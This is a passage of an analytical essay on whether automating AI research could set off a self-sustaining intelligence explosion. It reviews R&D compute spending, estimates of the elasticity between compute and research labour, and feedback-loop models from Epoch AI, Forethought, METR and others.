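OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of this went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

The $5 billion estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. The final runs' share would be 12.5 per cent if the guess were one year and 8 per cent if it were three, so the choice hardly matters. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3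 an hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives roughly $390 million. Taking the top of every range gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the total.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with estimates for the models the companies had released.

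| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The multiple is smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments get fewer operations out of each dollar than final runs do. Chips sit idle while researchers debug a failed job or decide what to try next. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's total FLOP would be just under six times that of its final runs.

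In the earlier example of a 10²⁹ FLOP training run, a multiple of 4 to 10 puts the whole project at 4 × 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. To perform 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, a laboratory would need about 32 million chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The training run alone would need 3.2 million.

The multiple describes what companies do, though, which may be more than the minimum that a compute bound concerns. Some of OpenAI's experiments were for products unrelated to automating research, such as the video generator Sora. Companies that follow the leaders might get by with fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded, although that figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes experiments for those models. In a separate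 article, Epoch AI concludes that such companies have still had to spend on experiments despite borrowing ideas.

Research compute can also grow while the final training run shrinks. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

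### Chips for the AI researchers

OpenAI's coding agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI reported separately that the research department's median use of Codex, its coding agent, had risen to 56 times its level seven months earlier.

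These figures measure usage, not the share of OpenAI's chips that the agents occupy. A rough calculation suggests that the share was still small. If OpenAI has a thousand researchers who each work 250 days a year, and all of them used agents at the median rate, they would consume $150 million of inference a year. At the 90th-percentile rate, they would consume $1.75 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so the shares would be 0.3 and 3.5 per cent. But usage is growing so fast that this could soon change. Another 56-fold increase would raise the lower share to 17 per cent of the same budget.

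If full automation took 100,000 AI researchers, each keeping one chip busy at 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, or 3 per cent of a 10²⁹ FLOP training run. Unless each researcher needs dozens of chips, inference adds little to the total. Inference matters more once the stock of chips is fixed, because a chip that runs a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

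### The compute-bottleneck argument

Machine learning is largely experimental, so researchers have to train a network to find out whether an idea works. According to the compute-bottleneck argument, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and no additional chips would have far more ideas than it could test, so its research would speed up at first and then stop accelerating.

Economists use a constant-elasticity production function to work out where the ceiling lies:

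R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the speed of research, K the compute for experiments, L the amount of research labour (human or AI), and a the weight on compute. K, L and R all equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour makes up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the speed of research.

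With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the formula describes research in which half of the time for each advance goes into waiting for experiments and half into thinking and programming. Unlimited AI labour can remove only the second half, so research goes at most twice as fast. With equal weights and any σ below 1, the maximum speedup is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 16 times when σ is 0.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
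|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give nearly the same speed, although only 0.8 implies a ceiling. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research without noticing which case it was in. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With an elasticity of 0.8, a weight of 70 per cent lowers the ceiling from 16 to about 4, and a weight of 30 per cent raises it to more than 120.

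People arguing for a bottleneck took σ from other industries because they had no better estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates across industries imply ceilings from 2 to about 100.

Compute is clearly scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. But this scarcity is weak evidence about σ, because a busy laboratory would value an extra chip at any elasticity.

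### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, from the way laboratories respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If each laboratory buys the cheapest mix of the two that gets its research done, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

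where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, and six times as much when σ is 2.58.

The data contain 27 observations, one per company and year, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That fraction comes from a report about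 OpenAI's spending in 2024.

These data give an estimate for σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 allowing for errors in the data. Labour would then easily replace compute, and there would be no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which a laboratory needs experiments close in size to its largest models, and raw compute matters only because it pays for them. The number of such experiments is

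E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the saving from extrapolation. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. In this version, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with it.

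Both results come from the same history. If labour and compute were complements, laboratories would have shifted their budgets towards staff as compute became cheaper, and they didn't. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them.

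The weakest input is the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments in the data never changes, so nobody can see how a laboratory behaves when it can run more of them. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier version could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Epoch AI also reads the figures for OpenAI differently, finding that most of what OpenAI called training spending did not go into final runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant for a decade, but there is no evidence that it did.

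The baseline estimate is less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. Calculating compute prices another way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, making compute and labour complements. Using only the years since 2020 gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Neither figure is clearly different from 1. In the frontier version, σ stays near or below zero in every check, but that version has the flaw just described.

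Neither version is clearly preferable. The baseline uses better data, but if it were the right model, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. Forecasters can't determine from the study whether the ceiling is 2 or whether there is none, but the study does show that the disagreement is over how far research depends on experiments near the size of the largest models.

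### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks they mostly can. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could choose its experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, remove waste from its software and extrapolate from small runs. He also points out that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. Davidson gives little weight to estimates from manufacturing because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of this effect.

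A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count. The number of these experiments doesn't rise with efficiency, because better algorithms raise their effective compute and that of the largest training run by the same proportion. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, Davidson's reply holds only if x rises as AI researchers become better than people at extrapolating.

The value of x could rise a lot. Testing an idea at 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the size of the final run takes about 1.4 per cent of that run's compute. A laboratory with nine times as much compute for research as for its final run could run nine tests at full size or more than 600 of these small series.

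Whether a small series is informative depends on how the gain grows with scale. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was visible even in the small networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, because the two curves already had different slopes. Researchers can detect that kind of gain in small runs by extrapolating the slope. Other techniques, such as the ones that did nothing for the small network in the Chicago experiments, may only begin to help above some size. Runs below that size can't reveal the gain, although a good theory might predict it.

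Davidson also answers the sceptic with historical evidence. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, but it is weaker if many gains depend on scale, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose the progress that comes from applying existing ideas at larger scales.

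The production function also ignores how good the workers are. For a different study, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six times. That exceeds the ceiling for a σ of 0.7 or less, even without superhuman researchers. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but Davidson is right that data on hiring more people of the same quality can't show the effect of hiring better ones. Those data are also poor evidence about very large changes, because the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in most studies, while an automated laboratory might increase its labour a thousandfold or more.

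Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of at least 32. If so, compute would hardly slow an intelligence explosion in its early stages but might well stop it later. He calls this tentative, and it rests partly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. That judgement gives a sceptic who finds a ceiling of 5 plausible no reason to change their mind.

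Even with a high σ, something other than compute could limit the speed of research. If an experiment takes twelve days, researchers must wait twelve days for the result, however many of them there are. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard growth models ignore the difficulty of dividing research among many workers and recombining the results. He thinks this difficulty could delay a technological singularity or even prevent it.

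### How much compute past innovations needed

A record of the compute used for earlier discoveries would show whether large experiments have been necessary so far. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware its inventors used.

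Most of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do the same work in eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a model. Some of these still took a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

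About half of the innovations would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that capping compute would not, by itself, slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This supports Davidson. The Transformer, the largest known gain, supports him most strongly because its advantage already showed in small experiments. But Barnett counts every innovation equally, so his half may represent much more or much less than half of the progress.

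Barnett acknowledges that his totals leave out a great deal. Papers report the experiments that worked and omit most of the failures. They also omit the earlier work an idea built on and the later runs in which other people checked that it still helped in a larger model. The data exclude post-training innovations and closed laboratories, which may have made discoveries with far more compute. So the totals are lower limits on the compute that people used, but not on the compute that the discoveries required, since researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments.

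The compute requirement is also rising. Among innovations that used significant compute, total use grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. This growth might mean that the easy discoveries have already been made, or that researchers use whatever hardware they have. Projects with more hardware tended to use more operations, which gives some support to the second explanation.

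If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A laboratory with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of experiments in a year, enough for about 3,000 projects of that size. If only one project in a hundred succeeded, the laboratory would produce about 30 innovations a year, nearly as many as Barnett found in two leading models. Compute on that scale doesn't look like a tight limit in 2028. But if the requirement kept growing 2.5-fold a year while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the same laboratory would produce only two innovations a year by 2031.

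### Measuring the elasticity directly

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ, which would avoid guesswork about wages and budgets. A company with many agents could run such a trial itself. It would randomly assign research teams to receive extra AI labour, extra chips, both or neither, give every team the same few months, and compare how much each improved the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues have also listed quantities they would like AI companies to measure and share.

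The extra labour would have to be large. With four times the labour and the same chips, a team should work 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 2.3 times as fast if it is 2.58, and differences in skill between teams could easily hide that gap. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted speeds are 2 and 35 times as fast. Nobody could have hired that many people for an experiment, but a company can start that many agents. The agents' work would have to be close to a human researcher's in quality, or the trial would measure their weakness instead of the shortage of compute.

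To settle the dispute over near-frontier experiments, the company would also need to test each team's best recipe in a training run perhaps a hundred times larger than any the team had been allowed. If the recipes from teams with many agents and few chips still did well at that size, small experiments would be good enough. If their improvements disappeared while those from teams with more chips remained, extra AI labour couldn't replace large experiments, and the ceiling would be real.

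## Testing whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A large supply of AI researchers could speed up a laboratory's work once, after which progress might hold its new pace or slow again. Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues turned this into a condition that forecasters can check against data. It requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1. The figures they had in September 2026 give a product of about 0.56, but some of those figures are guesses, and one change to them would lift the product above 1.

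*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips also power better tools for designing chips. Yet the chip industry has needed more and more research effort to keep its progress steady.

### Building the condition

An elasticity works like an exponent. If research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, its elasticity with respect to that number is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes and add up across separate chains that lead to the same result.

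The simplest version of the model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and L is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. In this version, progress accelerates by itself only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same.

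AI adds a second route from efficiency back to research. Better algorithms make a model more capable with the same training compute, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

(response of Ȧ to A) + (response of Ȧ to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1

where each response is an elasticity. Suppose β is 1, which makes the first term zero, and 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable. If 1 per cent more capability produces 0.4 per cent more improvements, the loop contributes 0.8 and progress slows down. If it produces 0.6 per cent more, the loop contributes 1.2 and progress accelerates.

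Shortages of chips, human judgement or training data can weaken the loop as it runs. They shrink the responses already in the condition rather than adding a term to it, so a laboratory that meets the condition one year can fail it the next.

To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then reads

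return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1 per cent rise in research effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. Forecasters can estimate it without knowing either exponent, because when efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

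### The calibration and its guesses

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort each grew about threefold a year |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute |
| Response of research effort to capability | Must exceed 0.15 | 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) |

On the scale used here, the last line means that one more index point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

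Nobody has measured that response directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies found no clear productivity gain for engineers. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. This would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself.

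That calculation compares an uplift reported for one model with the score of another. The staff were also judging their own productivity, and the economists think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Making staff more productive also raises research effort less than proportionally, because experiments need chips as well. By one estimate, salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a 1 per cent rise in staff productivity adds only a third of 1 per cent to research effort, even a fourfold uplift raises research effort by about 3 per cent for each point of the score.

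The return of 1 is no more certain. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from the 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues, and Ho's later best guess for all of training is tenfold. The threefold growth in research effort does not include the recent surge in AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

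The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Rise in research effort per index point | Rise needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 instead of 4 | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 4, affecting only staff, a third of costs | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 9% | 23% | 0.38 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

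The last row meets the condition, but its inputs don't fit together well. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would add 15 index points a year even without more training compute. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points from better algorithms and more compute combined. A tenfold gain is easier to believe if the slope is flatter, but each gain in efficiency would add less capability, and the product would fall again. The result depends on how many points a year algorithms add. At 9 per cent a point, with research effort growing threefold a year, they would have to add about 13 to meet the condition.

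The 9 per cent is also an average, and the economists expect the response to rise. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is already above the threshold. This is consistent with the survey. In a note for METR, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

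Faster progress wouldn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself either, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in spending on compute. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as in earlier years. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports critics' reply that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster.

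Spending data provide another way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability. If a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs, this response equals γ multiplied by the share of its research budget spent on inference to run AI researchers. Here γ measures how far one more index point can replace extra AI researchers. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, the laboratory would have to spend just over half of its research budget on inference if γ is 0.3, while even the whole budget would fall slightly short if γ is 0.15.

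This makes the threshold look distant, but it leaves out a second loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. METR has some evidence that this loop is weak so far. When it used agents to speed up NanoGPT training, they found cheap improvements early, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

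### After AI has taken over the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI already does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. They define the return r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Software doubles when the AI workforce's output doubles, either because the same chips run twice as many AI researchers or because the researchers become correspondingly better.

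That assumption accounts for much of the difference from the calibration. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling the software doubles the research labour, so the two responses that follow the return to research multiply to 1, and Eth and Davidson only have to ask whether r exceeds 1. In 2026 laboratories, where people still do much of the work, the two responses multiply to about 0.56.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r stays constant and the first doubling takes 30 days, as in one of their examples, the gains arrive as follows.

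| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 2.5 years | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

With an r of 0.7, progress fades, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought compares this gain with the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software, chips and spending together. Asking only whether the loop sustains itself would miss this first-year gain.

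In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined the speed and size of such a surge. Both depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Raising r from 1 to 2 shortens the time needed by about two months if only a 32-fold gain is possible, and by more than six months if a 1,000-fold gain is possible. Every figure in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so a first doubling of 60 days instead of 30 would double them all.

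Estimates of r come from fields where gains in efficiency can be compared with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Most of these are close enough to 1 that a small error in counting researchers could put the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

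Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. They think post-training methods and running models faster could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by perhaps another factor of two. This gives a range of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would not have that growth.

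The adjustments are judgements, and the result depends on them more than on the data. The final range includes a 1,000-fold gain in about three months and the same gain in 84 years. Halving r has roughly the same effect as assuming that labour and experimental compute each contribute half of research effort. If experiments matter more than that, for the reasons in the previous section, r should be lower still.

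Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even with an r of 2, which is high enough for an explosion, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last.

New models also take months to train, which could slow the loop even when r is high. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, it could train three times faster and still put ten times the effective compute into the next model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion, not prevent it. That seems reasonable for the first few generations, but to keep shortening runs, the laboratory would have to give up more and more of the gain in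 capability.

### Do more agents produce more research?

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to be superhuman in fields where computers can check answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doesn't expect runaway acceleration without a conceptual breakthrough.

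Cunningham and colleagues' formula also gives a gap as large as Naam's if uplift affects only the third of research costs spent on staff. The loop is then about 5 times too weak to sustain itself at an uplift of 4, and about 11 times too weak at an uplift of 2. Whether the loop falls just short or far short therefore depends on how much of an engineer's reported gain counts as extra research.

Naam cites evidence from OpenAI that little of it counts. OpenAI's staff used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, an elasticity of about 0.1. Without human help, its models succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, far shorter than the coding tasks in METR's tests. The token figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shortage of chips would limit the number of experiments however good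 the agents were, and the agents may have made each experiment more informative.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam then considers the number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson use a simple model for illustration, in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent λ of about 1.4. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

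Experiments with groups of agents suggest much smaller returns. Naam finds that more agents solve many problems faster but can solve only slightly harder ones. In the clearest results, performance rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. If research output grows logarithmically, the loop slows down, because each doubling of the agents adds a fixed amount of research while each improvement takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

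This argument is strong for a laboratory that sets all its agents on one hard problem, but weaker for one with thousands of separate ideas to test, since Naam says that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. The experiments also vary the number of agents while keeping the same model, whereas a working feedback loop would improve the model too. Naam doesn't claim that the returns are fixed, and he wants forecasters to update their estimates as better data arrive.

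The opposite assumption, that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, also has implausible consequences. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The essay therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. Making AI researchers need less compute raises only the yield. If they can't choose research directions, running more of them doesn't add that skill.

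Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models will become central to building their successors but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes one source of friction. If agents can do 90 per cent of a project and people have to do the rest, an unlimited number of agents makes the project at most ten times faster. Lambert adds that one researcher can usefully direct three or four agents and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day.

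He also expects leaders to keep deciding which projects get scarce chips, and the best researchers to keep combining many changes at once, which is harder than improving a single measure. His conclusion follows if people keep doing these jobs, but not if their 10 per cent share of the work shrinks. Once they do only 1 per cent, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects something like this. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. The comparison is suggestive, but a proof can be checked in hours, while finding out whether a new architecture was worth trying can take a large training run.

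### Loops that run through other laboratories and through money

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Lambert's frictions amount to a low χ. When R exceeds 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.2 (made-up numbers), R is 1.25. If reviewers can't keep up with the agents and only a third of the benefit survives, R falls to 0.83.

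The threshold is almost the same as the economists', but the model also includes the delay before a gain feeds back through a finished successor. With an R of 1.25 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small gain can grow by at most 25 per cent every six months, however many researchers the laboratory has. The effect would take about a year and a half to double, so an amplifying loop could look like ordinary progress for a long time.

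In the simplest version, extra chips and researchers speed up progress without changing R, so a laboratory could not cross the threshold by adding more of either. This assumes that compute affects only the baseline pace. If a shortage of chips also keeps good ideas from reaching the next model, more chips would raise χ and could lift R above 1.

Several laboratories can sustain the feedback loop together even if none could alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories produces a further gain of 0.7 there and, through publications, former employees or access to models, a gain of 0.4 at the other. The gains would fade if the laboratories were isolated, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the gains grow. An estimate based on one company's data can therefore miss an acceleration across the field.

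Burtsev also expects any one research approach to reach a limit. In an illustrative version of the model, progress gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left before that limit. If a loop starts with an R of 1.5, its R drops to 1 after it covers a third of the initial distance to the limit, unless the gain a rises or a new architecture moves the limit. None of these numbers is an estimate for a real laboratory, so a forecaster can't use the model to determine which side of the threshold the field is on.

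Revenue adds a slower loop, because more capable models bring in more money to buy chips and data. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analysed such loops in a 2026 working paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues use its method to include them in their own condition. The loops' contributions add up, so a research loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself could still accelerate when combined with the revenue loop.

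The money loop could sustain itself even without automated research. If capability responds to training compute with an elasticity of 6.5, the loop sustains itself once each index point raises the budget for chips by more than about 15 per cent. The whole economy looks far from that threshold. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in three years. A single AI company is closer. Revenue at such companies has grown about threefold a year. That would meet the threshold if capability rose by no more than 7 points a year, but Claude's rose faster.

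This loop belongs in a forecast of how fast AI will improve, but not in a test of self-sustaining acceleration, because that test holds training compute fixed.

### How an acceleration could stay narrow or stall

The feedback loop depends only on the capabilities that improve algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency added half as much broad capability as it did the year before, AI research would accelerate while broad capability grew at a constant rate.

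Training data could cause such a split. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that models can generate far more of it for mathematics and programming than for work that is hard to check. But narrow progress could also help in other areas. For example, an automated laboratory trying to improve benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples, which would ease the data shortage there.

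A loop can also run strongly for a while and then stop because AI has improved only part of the process. If training requires two steps whose compute costs add, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiencies of the steps, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both steps start with an efficiency of 2, so that overall efficiency, A, is 1, and AI can improve only the second step. Making that step ten times as efficient raises A to 1.82, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises A to 1.98. However efficient the second step becomes, A never reaches 2. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second step raises A by 0.5 per cent. After the hundredfold gain, another 1 per cent improvement raises A by 0.01 per cent.

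Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can also happen when the part of the work that AI is improving has little room left to improve. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, whereas researchers have improved some other algorithms by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. If so, early measurements would overstate how long the acceleration can last. A laboratory could test this by recording which parts of training its agents improve and how much of the remaining cost those parts account for.

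The compute bound itself can return after automation if new algorithms work only in large training runs. As an extreme case, the economists consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

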